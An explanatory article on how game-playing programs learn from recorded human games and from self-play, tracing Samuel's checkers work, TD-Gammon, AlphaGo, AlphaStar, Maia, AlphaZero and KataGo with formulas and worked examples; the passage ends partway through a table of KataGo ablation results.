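# How game-playing AI learns from recorded human games and from playing against itself

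## The method in outline and the terms it uses

Many game-playing programs learn from data and practice, without a programmer writing down how to play well. Training usually has two stages. The program first learns to copy human moves from a large collection of recorded games. It then plays a great many games against itself and adjusts its play to favor the choices that win. AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II from the company DeepMind, went through both stages. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, skipped the first stage and started from random play, which researchers call training from scratch.

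### One program through both stages

The designers of a chess program might begin with a million replays. A replay is the full record of a finished game. In chess, that means the result and the list of moves, from which anyone can rebuild every position. The designers would then split the replays into pairs, each with a position and the move a person chose there.

Researchers use these pairs to train a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. The policy is usually a neural network, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In a position where White can recapture a knight, the policy might give the recapture 70%, a check 10%, and spread the rest over the other legal moves. At the start these probabilities are close to arbitrary. For each pair, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the move the person made becomes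 slightly more probable. This is called imitation learning, and after enough of it the program opens and develops its pieces much as a human player would. It also makes the mistakes human players make. If most players in the collection fell into a certain opening trap, a policy that imitates them accurately will fall into it too, because the training so far does not distinguish winning moves from losing ones.

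For the second stage, the designers need a simulator, which is software that applies the rules of the game. Given a chess position and a move, it produces the next position, rejects illegal moves such as putting one's own king in check, and ends the game at checkmate. Two copies of the policy play each other in the simulator. At the end of each game, the program receives a reward, which is a number that measures success (such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to obtain more of this reward. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea as specifying the desired outcome and leaving the behaviour open. For example, the designers don't tell the chess program to castle early, but if castling early wins more games, the program becomes more likely to do it.

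The result of a game is weak evidence about any single move, since the loser may have played thirty-nine good moves and one terrible one. A value function helps by estimating how likely a player is to win from a given situation. For example, a chess player who is a queen up with a safe king might get 0.98. If the estimate for White drops from 0.6 to 0.2 right after a White move, the training procedure can treat that move as a mistake without waiting for the game to end.

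The value function also helps with search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. A chess player who thinks "I take, the pawn takes back, and then my rook hangs" is searching three moves deep. In a program, the policy can narrow down which continuations to examine, and the value function scores the positions where the search stops.

Many learning programs also keep a replay buffer, which is easily confused with a replay, such as a grandmaster's game from 1972. The buffer stores the program's own recent experience, such as the positions our chess program generated against itself in the last hour. The training procedure draws on this experience repeatedly, then discards it as newer games come in.

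*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play to include play against both copies and past versions of oneself. This differs from practice against a fixed opponent. Suppose the chess program trained only against one unchanging rival that always answers a certain pawn push badly. It would learn to make that push, win nearly every game, and have little left to learn, yet it might be hopeless against anyone else. In self-play, the same trick stops working once the other copy has learned the right reply, so both sides have to find something better. Self-play still does not guarantee steady progress, because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

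To find out whether the training has helped, the designers need a scale. Elo ratings, long familiar to chess players, are numbers computed from game results whose differences predict future results. With d for the rating difference, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts about 91%. Ratings are relative to the pool of players that produced them, so if a program has played only its own earlier versions, a gain of a thousand points doesn't show how well it would do against a person.

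How well the method works depends a good deal on two properties of the game. Chess is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Monopoly is not zero-sum between any two of its players, since a trade of streets can help both at the expense of a third. Chess also has perfect information, which means that players move one at a time and each can see the whole position and its history. Zhang and colleagues contrast Go, which also has perfect information, with Texas Hold'em poker. Poker has imperfect information because the opponents' private cards are hidden, so a player has to work with probabilities and bluffs.

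### Checkers, 1959

Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel reported on a program for the IBM 704 computer that improved by playing itself. It searched at least three moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of 16 features, such as mobility and control of the centre, which it chose from Samuel's list of 38. This sum was what would now be called a value function. A separate term for the advantage in pieces had a fixed weight and defined the program's goal. Samuel noted that if the sign of this term were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

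His first attempts to have one program learn while playing both sides mostly failed, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move. It compared its earlier score for a position with the score from a search one turn later, and if the later score was higher, it gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favor. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to get it unstuck.

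In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play was extremely poor in the first seven games. By the third group of seven, some fairly good amateurs who tried the program called it "tricky but beatable". Alpha won only two of the last seven games and lost five, although by then the program was close to being "a better-than-average player". Beta had inherited Alpha's improvements, so Alpha's score against it was a poor measure of how well either played. The program still had odd gaps, and after 28 games it could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner, which is a known win.

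Samuel later also trained his program on recorded human games. His 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes "book learning" from roughly 250,000 positions in master games. The program ranked the legal moves in each position, compared its ranking with the master's move, and adjusted its scoring to fit. This was an early form of imitation learning, and its great advantage was speed, since the program could process 300 to 600 moves a minute, against roughly one a minute in actual games. After training on about 174,000 moves, the best version ranked the master's move strictly first in 38% of a set of test positions, without any search. That figure somewhat understates its play, since a position may have two good moves and a book records only one. Still, the program remained below master level. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, beat a book-trained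 version in all four games they played by mail, though it drew one hurried game over the board.

### Backgammon, early 1990s

Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon persuaded many researchers of what self-play could do. Backgammon is a race between two players who move their checkers around a board according to dice rolls. A lone checker, called a blot, can be hit and sent back to the start. Deep search is impractical because each turn has 21 distinct possible rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so good play depends on judging positions well.

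Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explained how a neural network learned this judgment. The network took in a board position and produced an estimate Y of the expected outcome. For each roll it scored every legal play, and the program made the play with the best score, for both sides. After each step the training rule changed the weights w by

change in w = α · (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k], summed over k = 1 to t

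Here Y[t] is the estimate at step t, α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning, and ∇Y[k] is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the estimate for position k. If the difference in the first bracket is positive, the estimate has risen from one position to the next, so the earlier estimate was probably too low and the rule raises it. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches positions further back. With λ at 0.5, the position one step earlier gets half the correction, the one before that a quarter, and so on. At the end of the game the actual result replaces Y[t+1], and this is the only point at which the rule uses real wins and losses. The method is called temporal-difference learning after these differences between successive estimates.

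The network started with random weights, so it played randomly. Early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, while human games take 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit the opponent, avoid leaving blots and build safe points (a point is one of the board's 24 spaces, and two checkers on it make it safe). These are basic rules of thumb that hold regardless of the rest of the position. The network learned ideas that depend on context, such as when a particular point turns from an asset into a liability, after tens of thousands of games.

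Using self-play alone, a network with 40 internal units, given only the number of checkers at each location, reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. This was below master strength but about level with Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon proper added features that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon, such as measures of how strong a blockade is, and later versions added a shallow search. Its best results therefore depended partly on human knowledge, though not on copying human moves. TD-Gammon, which trained by self-play, became far stronger than Neurogammon with the same hand-made features, but some of that gap may simply reflect how many more games self-play could supply.

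In late 1991, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.1 finished a 40-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Dice partly decide each game, so a few dozen games are too few to show which of two such closely matched players is better, and experts' analysis of individual moves is at least as useful as the score. Kit Woolsey, one of the top-rated players of the time, thought the program was better than him in complicated positions but weaker in technical ones that a person can calculate.

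TD-Gammon is best known for its effect on opening play. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting". They moved a single checker to their 5 point, where it was likely to be hit but would become a strong asset if the opponent missed. TD-Gammon instead "split" its two rearmost checkers. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program played out both choices thousands of times with different dice, a procedure called a rollout, and splitting did better. A rollout is not fully independent evidence, because the program being tested also plays all the moves. But a few top players then tried the split in tournaments and did well. Tesauro reported that slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

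### Why games suit the method

The most obvious reason games suit learning programs is that a computer can simulate backgammon or chess without a physical board, as often as its owner likes. Tesauro contrasted this with financial markets, where a learning program may have only a fixed amount of past data. Games also end with a clear result, so nobody has to judge whether the program did well. Samuel studied checkers partly because it has a definite goal and definite, known rules, and he remarked that many problems of economic importance have no such rules.

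Self-play gives the program an opponent of equal strength at every stage of training. A beginner who meets only grandmasters loses every game, and because the reward never changes, the beginner can't use it to tell which moves were better. Two equal players each win about half of their decisive games, however badly they play, so even a beginning program can learn from the results.

Backgammon had another advantage over most games. Its dice led TD-Gammon into a wide variety of positions, and even random play eventually finished a game. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, a program playing itself may reach only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks fine because its opponent never leaves that range either. Two random players might also move their pieces back and forth forever, leaving no result to learn from. He expected chess and Go programs to need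 another source of randomness, either varied starting positions or moves drawn according to probabilities.

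## Learning to copy recorded human games

Imitation learning lets a program learn sensible moves without a long search that starts from random play. AlphaStar and AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, both began training with imitation learning. Some chess researchers also use it simply to predict what people will play.

### From a replay to a trained policy

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the splitting of replays into pairs of situation and action as flattening the data, since training can then treat each pair as a separate example. For each pair, a number called the loss measures how badly the policy predicted the person's choice. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single move is

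loss = −ln(probability the policy gave to the move the person made)

Suppose a chess position has three legal moves. The policy gives them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and the person played the first. The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. It would have been 0.11 if the policy had given that move 90%, and 4.61 if it had given it 1%, so confident wrong predictions produce the largest losses.

The training procedure then changes the network to reduce the loss. The network gives each move a raw score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The loss falls fastest if the procedure raises the score of the person's move in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that move's own probability. In our example, a small step changes the three scores by +0.08, −0.05 and −0.03. The probabilities become about 22%, 48% and 30%, and the loss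 drops to 1.51. A real network computes its scores from millions of shared weights, so a step for one position also shifts the probabilities in similar positions. This is how the policy learns to assign sensible probabilities to moves in positions that nobody in the data reached.

After many such steps, the policy approaches the mixture of choices in the data. If 60% of the players who reached a position took a knight and 40% gave check, the average loss is lowest when the policy gives those moves probabilities of 60% and 40%. Accuracy usually means the share of positions in which the policy's most probable move is the one the person made, so even a policy that matched the data exactly would score only 60% in this position.

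### AlphaGo's human-trained network

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's first policy network learned from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games. The games were played on the KGS Go server by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the upper part of the amateur scale. The researchers set aside a million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest in all eight rotations and reflections, because rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

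The network predicted the human move in 57.0% of the test positions, while the best earlier result from another group was 44.4%. Small differences in accuracy had a large effect on playing strength. A larger version of the network was half a percentage point more accurate than the standard one and won 67% of the games between them when neither used search.

Still, the network was weaker than the players it had copied. Without search, it had an Elo rating of 1517 in a tournament of Go programs. It won 55% of its games against Pachi, a program that had reached 2 dan on KGS, but only 8% against Crazy Stone, which had reached 6 dan.

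Human games worked less well for training a value function. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result, so 160,000 games contain only 160,000 results to learn from. A value network trained on these games largely memorised their results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues solved this by training the network on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game.

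The finished program still used the policy trained on human games, which guided the search better than a stronger policy improved by self-play. The researchers presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

### AlphaStar's first stage

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other's bases. A player sees enemy units only when they are near the player's own units. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with different units.

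A single action combines several choices, such as what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before acting again. This gives about 10^26 possible actions at each step, far too many for a network to list. AlphaStar's policy therefore makes the choices one after another, each depending on the ones before, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of these choices. If the policy gave a probability of 50% to the person's type of action, then 40% to their selection of units, then 10% to their target, the whole action had a probability of 2%. Its loss of 3.91 is the sum of the losses for the three choices.

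The training data came from 971,000 replays of players with an MMR (StarCraft II's version of an Elo rating) above 3,500, the top 22%. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a later project with a similar dataset, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) noted that an average game lasts 11 minutes, or about 15,000 steps of the game's internal clock. To turn the replays into pairs, they kept only the steps at which the player acted, along with the delay until the next action, which made each record twelve times shorter. Each game gives two records, one from each player's side.

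StarCraft players in the same early situation can have very different plans. One may be preparing an early attack while another is building up an economy, and a policy that mixes the two may do neither properly. AlphaStar's designers therefore gave the policy an extra input, z, which summarizes the player's strategy. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. This let the policy learn what a player following that plan would do next. In 10% of cases the designers set z to zero, so the policy also learned to play without a strategy summary.

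The designers then fine-tuned the policy by continuing its training on a smaller set of 16,000 games, all won by players above 6,200 MMR. In games between two Protoss players, this raised the policy's win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96%. The Elite opponent is a modest test, since DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about an earlier version of the program, put it at around gold level for a human player, the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues.

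Games against people on Battle.net, the official online service, were more informative. After imitation alone, the program reached an MMR of 3,947 with Terran, 3,607 with Protoss and 3,544 with Zerg, based on 30 games for each. Its average of 3,699 was above 84% of ranked players, just above the minimum rating for the original dataset, and about 2,500 points below the winners whose games the designers used for fine-tuning. Self-play later closed much of that gap.

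Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), an independent team at Tencent, found in *TStarBot-X* that plain imitation learning on the replays gave poor results. They trained a policy on 309,571 games between Zerg players, after cleaning up ambiguous commands. For example, the game records a generic "smart" click that means "attack" when a player aims it at an enemy unit, but something else when they click on one of their own buildings. The policy beat the Elite opponent in only 68% of games. The ordinary loss counts every action equally, but a player might order a crucial building once in a game and move units hundreds of times. The researchers therefore gave less weight to very common actions, such as waiting, and up to ten times more weight to rare ones. This raised the win rate to 85%, and fine-tuning on 1,500 games involving highly rated players raised it to 90%.

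Replays also record who won and how good the players were. Mathieu and colleagues gave the policy each player's skill rating (MMR) during training, then set this input to its highest value when the program played. Their best programs also learned a value function from the replays and used it to improve on the copied policy. Without any self-play, these programs won 90% of games against the earlier AlphaStar policy trained by imitation. Several more ambitious methods for learning from fixed data did worse than plain copying, and some never beat the weakest test opponent.

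### Whether a copier can beat the people it copies

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the intuitive claim that a program can't become better than its teachers by copying them, and also found a way around it. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the copying of experts' mistakes as a core limitation of the method.

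Their proof assumes that the players all face the same positions and contribute equally to the data, and that the program learns their average behaviour exactly. If the program then picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it has learned, its expected reward is the average of the players' rewards, which can't be higher than the best player's.

The program can avoid this by favoring its most probable moves. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it does so. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose that in a certain position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. At temperature 1, the program also finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near 0 practically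 always. The effect is like taking a vote among the players, because they choose the best move more often than any single mistake.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data presented each game as text, without a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first was rated more than 400 points above the best players in its data. The researchers measured these ratings in games against the chess program Stockfish, whose ratings on Lichess were uncertain by about 50 points, so measurement error can't explain the gain.

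Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which is consistent with the idea that the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. But the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers argue that this is because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Consistent with this, they found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated group.

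A vote also fails if most people make the same mistake, as with a popular opening trap. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied when a model can outperform the experts it copies, using simulated experts who wrote sentences about invented facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a language model trained on their writing got over 80% right by always giving its most probable answer. The researchers also described how a model can beat the experts without a vote if people appear in the data mostly where they are competent. In chess, the copier might learn one opening mainly from players who specialise in it and another from a different group, and so handle both better than any single player.

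These results show that the simple claim is false, but they are limited. Copying can remove mistakes only if the better move is already common in the data, and Zhang and colleagues say their experiment is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise. The copying policies in AlphaGo and AlphaStar played well below the level of the best players in their data, probably in part because strong players calculate ahead and a policy without search does not.

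### How small errors compound

The argument about voting applies to one position at a time, and it depends on the program meeting the same kinds of positions in play as it did in training. In a game, the program's own moves help determine which positions it meets. Suppose a Go policy trained to copy strong amateurs makes a bad move that none of them would make. The new position is unlike most of its training data, so its next prediction is less reliable and another bad move becomes more likely. The recorded games contain few examples of recovering from such mistakes, because strong players rarely make them.

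A simple calculation shows why long games make this worse. Let ε be the chance on each move that the program leaves familiar ground, and assume the worst case, in which it never returns. The chance that it is still on familiar ground after T moves is

(1 − ε)^T

With an error rate ε of 0.1%, the program spends on average about 5 moves of a 100-move game in unfamiliar positions, but about 19 moves of a 200-move game. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of such moves because a longer game has more chances for a mistake and more moves left to play after one. An average StarCraft II game has roughly 1,250 recorded actions per player, so at the same error rate the program would reach unfamiliar positions in about 71% of games.

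How well a network trained on human games plays depends partly on how it handles new situations. In the Lichess data, most middlegame positions after move 16 occur only once, so a chess policy is nearly always in a position it has never seen, yet it can play reasonably well if the position is of a familiar kind. StarCraft II is harder because even millions of replays cover a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of situation and action, and an unpredictable opponent adds to the variety. Unfamiliar positions may explain why AlphaGo's copying policy was weak, though ordinary misjudgments in familiar positions could equally explain it. Self-play reduces the problem of unfamiliar positions because the program trains on the positions its own moves lead to.

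### Copying to predict people

Maia, a series of chess models whose latest version is Maia-3, is designed to predict the moves people play. It therefore has to learn the blunders in its training data, which are of no use to a program meant to win. Such models can serve as realistic practice partners or show students the mistakes that players at their level tend to make.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained Maia-3 on Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels counted equally. The model receives both players' ratings and predicts the move that a person with the moving player's rating would make. It also receives the previous seven positions. Under the rules of chess, most of this history doesn't affect which move is best, but it helps the model predict human moves because people follow plans.

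On a standard set of 884,049 positions, Maia-3 predicted the person's move 57.1% of the time. Allie, the previous best model, scored 55.9%, Maia-2 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. The maximum possible score is unknown, but it is far below 100% for amateurs because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. Stronger players are mostly easier to predict. In a separate test on slower games, *Matilda* (2026) found that Maia-3's accuracy rose from 52% for players rated 900 to 1200 to 61% for those rated 2500 to 2800, then fell to 58% above that.

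Whether a network learns to predict human moves or to win depends more on its training data than on its design. Monroe and colleagues also trained the same type of network on games that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Leela was more than 100 Elo points stronger with this network than with an older type.

Maia-3 does not take the clock into account, and its designers left out moves made after a player had dropped below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) describes a similar model that takes each player's remaining time as an input. It correctly predicted 56.8% of 1.49 million moves from May 2026, compared with 55.5% for Maia-3. Some of that lead comes from including very fast games, which Maia-3 had not trained on. The lead was only 0.4 percentage points under Maia-3's own test conditions.

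Dziwniel and Lu also compared two smaller models that were nearly identical except that only one received the clock as input. The model without the clock played slightly too weakly when people had plenty of time and too strongly when they had almost none, because it had learned an average of the two. In positions where the players were in serious time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and the model with the clock blundered on 11.4%. When the researchers changed its clock input to show plenty of time, it blundered on 9.0% of moves in the same positions.

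## How playing against oneself makes a program stronger

A program that copies people can learn to favor a better move only if that move is already common in their games. Self-play has no such limit. The program's opponent knows exactly as much as it does, but the program gets new information from the simulator, which applies the rules to every move and determines who won.

A program can learn to play a simple game well from rules and results alone. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A program that begins with random moves soon learns that it can win from a pile of one or two, because taking all the stones ends the game in its favor. It can then learn that three stones is a lost position for the player to move, since either choice leaves the opponent one or two. From there it can learn to take one stone from a pile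 of four, which leaves the opponent three, and so on to larger piles. Learning in chess or Go also tends to spread backwards from the end of the game, and the network applies what it has learned to similar positions.

Self-play also helps because the opponent improves at the same pace as the program. From a pile of five, the right move is to take two stones and leave three. Taking one stone is a mistake, but against an opponent who moves at random it still wins 75% of the time if the program plays well afterwards. In self-play, the other copy soon learns the right reply, and the program's losses then correct the value function, which had rated the mistake too highly.

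Programs turn such results into a better policy in two main ways. Go and chess programs mostly use search to find better moves and then train the network to copy them. AlphaStar used policy gradients, which make an action more probable if it led to a better result than the value function predicted.

### Search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero also learned by imitation, but it copied the results of its own search instead of human moves. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as becoming its own teacher. Its neural network takes in a Go position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The probabilities are a first guess, made without looking ahead.

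In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain how Monte Carlo tree search improves on this guess. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this new position once, and the program adds it to the tree. The program then goes back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value. A position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so the sign of the value flips at every step.

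At each position in the tree, the simulation follows the move a with the highest score under a formula known as PUCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move so far. P(a) is the move's prior, the probability the network gave it before the search. N(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the total for all moves in the position, and C is a constant. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves with a high prior but few visits. A move's bonus drops each time a simulation visits it and rises slowly while the search tries other moves, so with enough simulations the average values determine which move the search tries.

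*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) traces PUCT to an older formula, UCT, which has a similar bonus but no priors. The priors matter a great deal in Go. An empty board has 361 points to play on, and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, so an even split would give each point only four or five visits.

When the search ends, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities:

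π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / (sum of N(b)^(1/τ) over all moves b)

At a temperature τ of 1, each move's probability is simply its share of the visits. The program uses these probabilities to choose its move, then searches again from the next position. At the end of the game, it labels every position with the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights w to reduce a combined loss:

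loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · ln p(a) + k · ‖w‖²

The first part is large if the network's value was far from the actual result. The second is the cross-entropy from imitation learning, with the search's probabilities in place of a person's move. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorize its data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which better search results improve the network and the improved network guides the next search.

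The loop depends on the values being informative. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that if every move had the same value, the visits would be roughly proportional to the priors. The network would then be learning to copy its own first guess. Early in training, the values are close to random, and the most reliable information comes from finished games and from simulations that reach the end of a game. Even later, a search with few simulations may produce a worse policy than the network's own. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that training on visit counts does not guarantee an improvement, though it has worked extremely well in practice.

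Tesauro had warned that a program playing itself in a game without dice might reach only a narrow range of positions. AlphaGo Zero added randomness in two ways. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it chose moves at random in proportion to how often the search had visited them, and after that it played the most visited one. It also mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the priors at the start of each search, so that any legal move had some chance of a visit. The search could still reject a move that turned out to be bad.

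### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. This invented example simplifies the search by giving each move a fixed value, which the program finds on its first visit to that move. Until then, the move's value counts as 0. The constant C in the formula is 1.

| Move | Prior | Value found by search | Visits out of 100 | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.09 | 20 | 0.20 |
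| B | 0.2 | 0.40 | 70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.10 |

The first four simulations go to move A because of its high prior. By then its score has dropped to 0.09 + 0.7 · 2/5, or 0.37. Move B still has no visits, and its score has risen to 0.2 · 2/1, or 0.40, so the fifth simulation goes to B. This visit shows that B is worth 0.40, and B then gets most of the visits. Move C's bonus becomes large enough for a first visit only after about 20 simulations.

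After 100 simulations, the three scores are almost equal, at about 0.42, 0.43 and 0.42. Move A still has a bonus of 0.33, which makes up for its low value, while B's bonus has shrunk to 0.03. The search now favors B over A by more than three to one, reversing the network's initial preference for A by the same margin.

Training now moves the network's probabilities towards the new target. The cross-entropy for this position is 1.43, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the target exactly. One small step, the same size as in the earlier imitation example, changes the probabilities from 70%, 20% and 10% to about 68%, 22% and 10%. Many such steps, in this and similar positions, can make B the network's first choice. The next search would then start with B and could use its simulations to examine the opponent's best replies. If one of those replies refuted B, B's value would fall and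 the visits would shift again.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero achieved

In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After three hours it played like a beginner who tries to capture as many stones as possible. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it learned about ladders, one of the first things people learn, only much later. A ladder is a chase that can run across the whole board, so a program may have to search many moves ahead to find out how it ends.

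After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match under the same conditions as the games with Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Part of the margin came from AlphaGo Zero's better network rather than from self-play from scratch. To measure the network's effect, the researchers trained several designs on the same set of self-play games. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and predicting moves and values with one network instead of two added about 600 more.

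A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, used nearly the same method but had first learned from human games.

Search during play also added more than 2,000 points to the final program's rating, which was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the program always played its network's most probable move. The lower rating is slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore given the network much of the strength that earlier programs got from search.

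AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each. Because chess and shogi can end in draws, it estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning. As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero had required a new network to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far before it could generate training games. DeepMind dropped this test for AlphaZero, which always used its latest network.

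In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that training AlphaZero took nine hours and 44 million games in chess, and 12 hours and 24 million games in shogi. Training was this fast because 5,000 TPUs generated the games. In a first match of 100 chess games, AlphaZero beat the leading program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that Stockfish had too little memory and that the fixed time of one minute per move kept it from saving time for critical positions.

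DeepMind answered much of this criticism in later matches. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in the computer chess championship it had won. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. By the Elo formula, this is a lead of only about 50 points, partly because strong chess programs draw so often. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version that used a strong opening book. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo.

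AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. The two programs used different hardware, so these numbers don't measure efficiency, but AlphaZero searched much more selectively. It beat Stockfish even when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Traditional chess programs assume the best play by both sides and judge a move by the single position at the end of that line of play, so one badly misjudged position can mislead them. AlphaZero averages over many positions, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors then tend to cancel out.

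### KataGo and Leela Chess Zero

These results took a lot of computing time. AlphaZero's main Go run used the equivalent of about 41 years on a single TPU, by Wu's estimate. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version, took about 74 years on a single graphics processor. Wu's own program, KataGo, became stronger than ELF OpenGo with about 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, roughly one-fiftieth as much. It began with random play and trained for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, playing 4.2 million games. KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo in three 400-game matches, winning between 60% and 64% of the games.

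One of Wu's improvements to KataGo addresses a conflict between training the policy and training the value function. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes, each search immediately provides a target for the policy, while the target for the value arrives only when the game ends. The value function therefore benefits from many quick games, but the policy needs long searches, because a short search rarely departs far from the network's first guess. KataGo ran a full search, initially of 600 simulations, on a quarter of its turns and a fast search of 100 simulations on the rest. It trained only on positions with a full search, and the fast searches let it finish more games.

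Another improvement gives the network more to learn from each game. Besides the winner, KataGo learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board at the end. If it lost because it had misjudged one corner, its ownership predictions were most wrong there, so training could correct that misjudgment. With only the result, finding the cause would require comparing many games.

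Wu also changed how the network learns from exploration. The random noise in AlphaZero's priors makes the search visit some bad moves, and the network then learns to give those moves a higher probability. Once KataGo's search tried a move, it visited that move a minimum number of times, in case a good move looked bad at first. Before training, KataGo subtracted the extra visits unless the move had turned out well.

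To measure what each technique contributed, Wu repeated about two days of training without it and estimated how much longer the program would need to reach the same strength.

| Technique removed | Extra training time needed |
|---|---|
| Predicting the score and the owner of each point | 65% |
| Combining information from the whole board inside the network | 60% |
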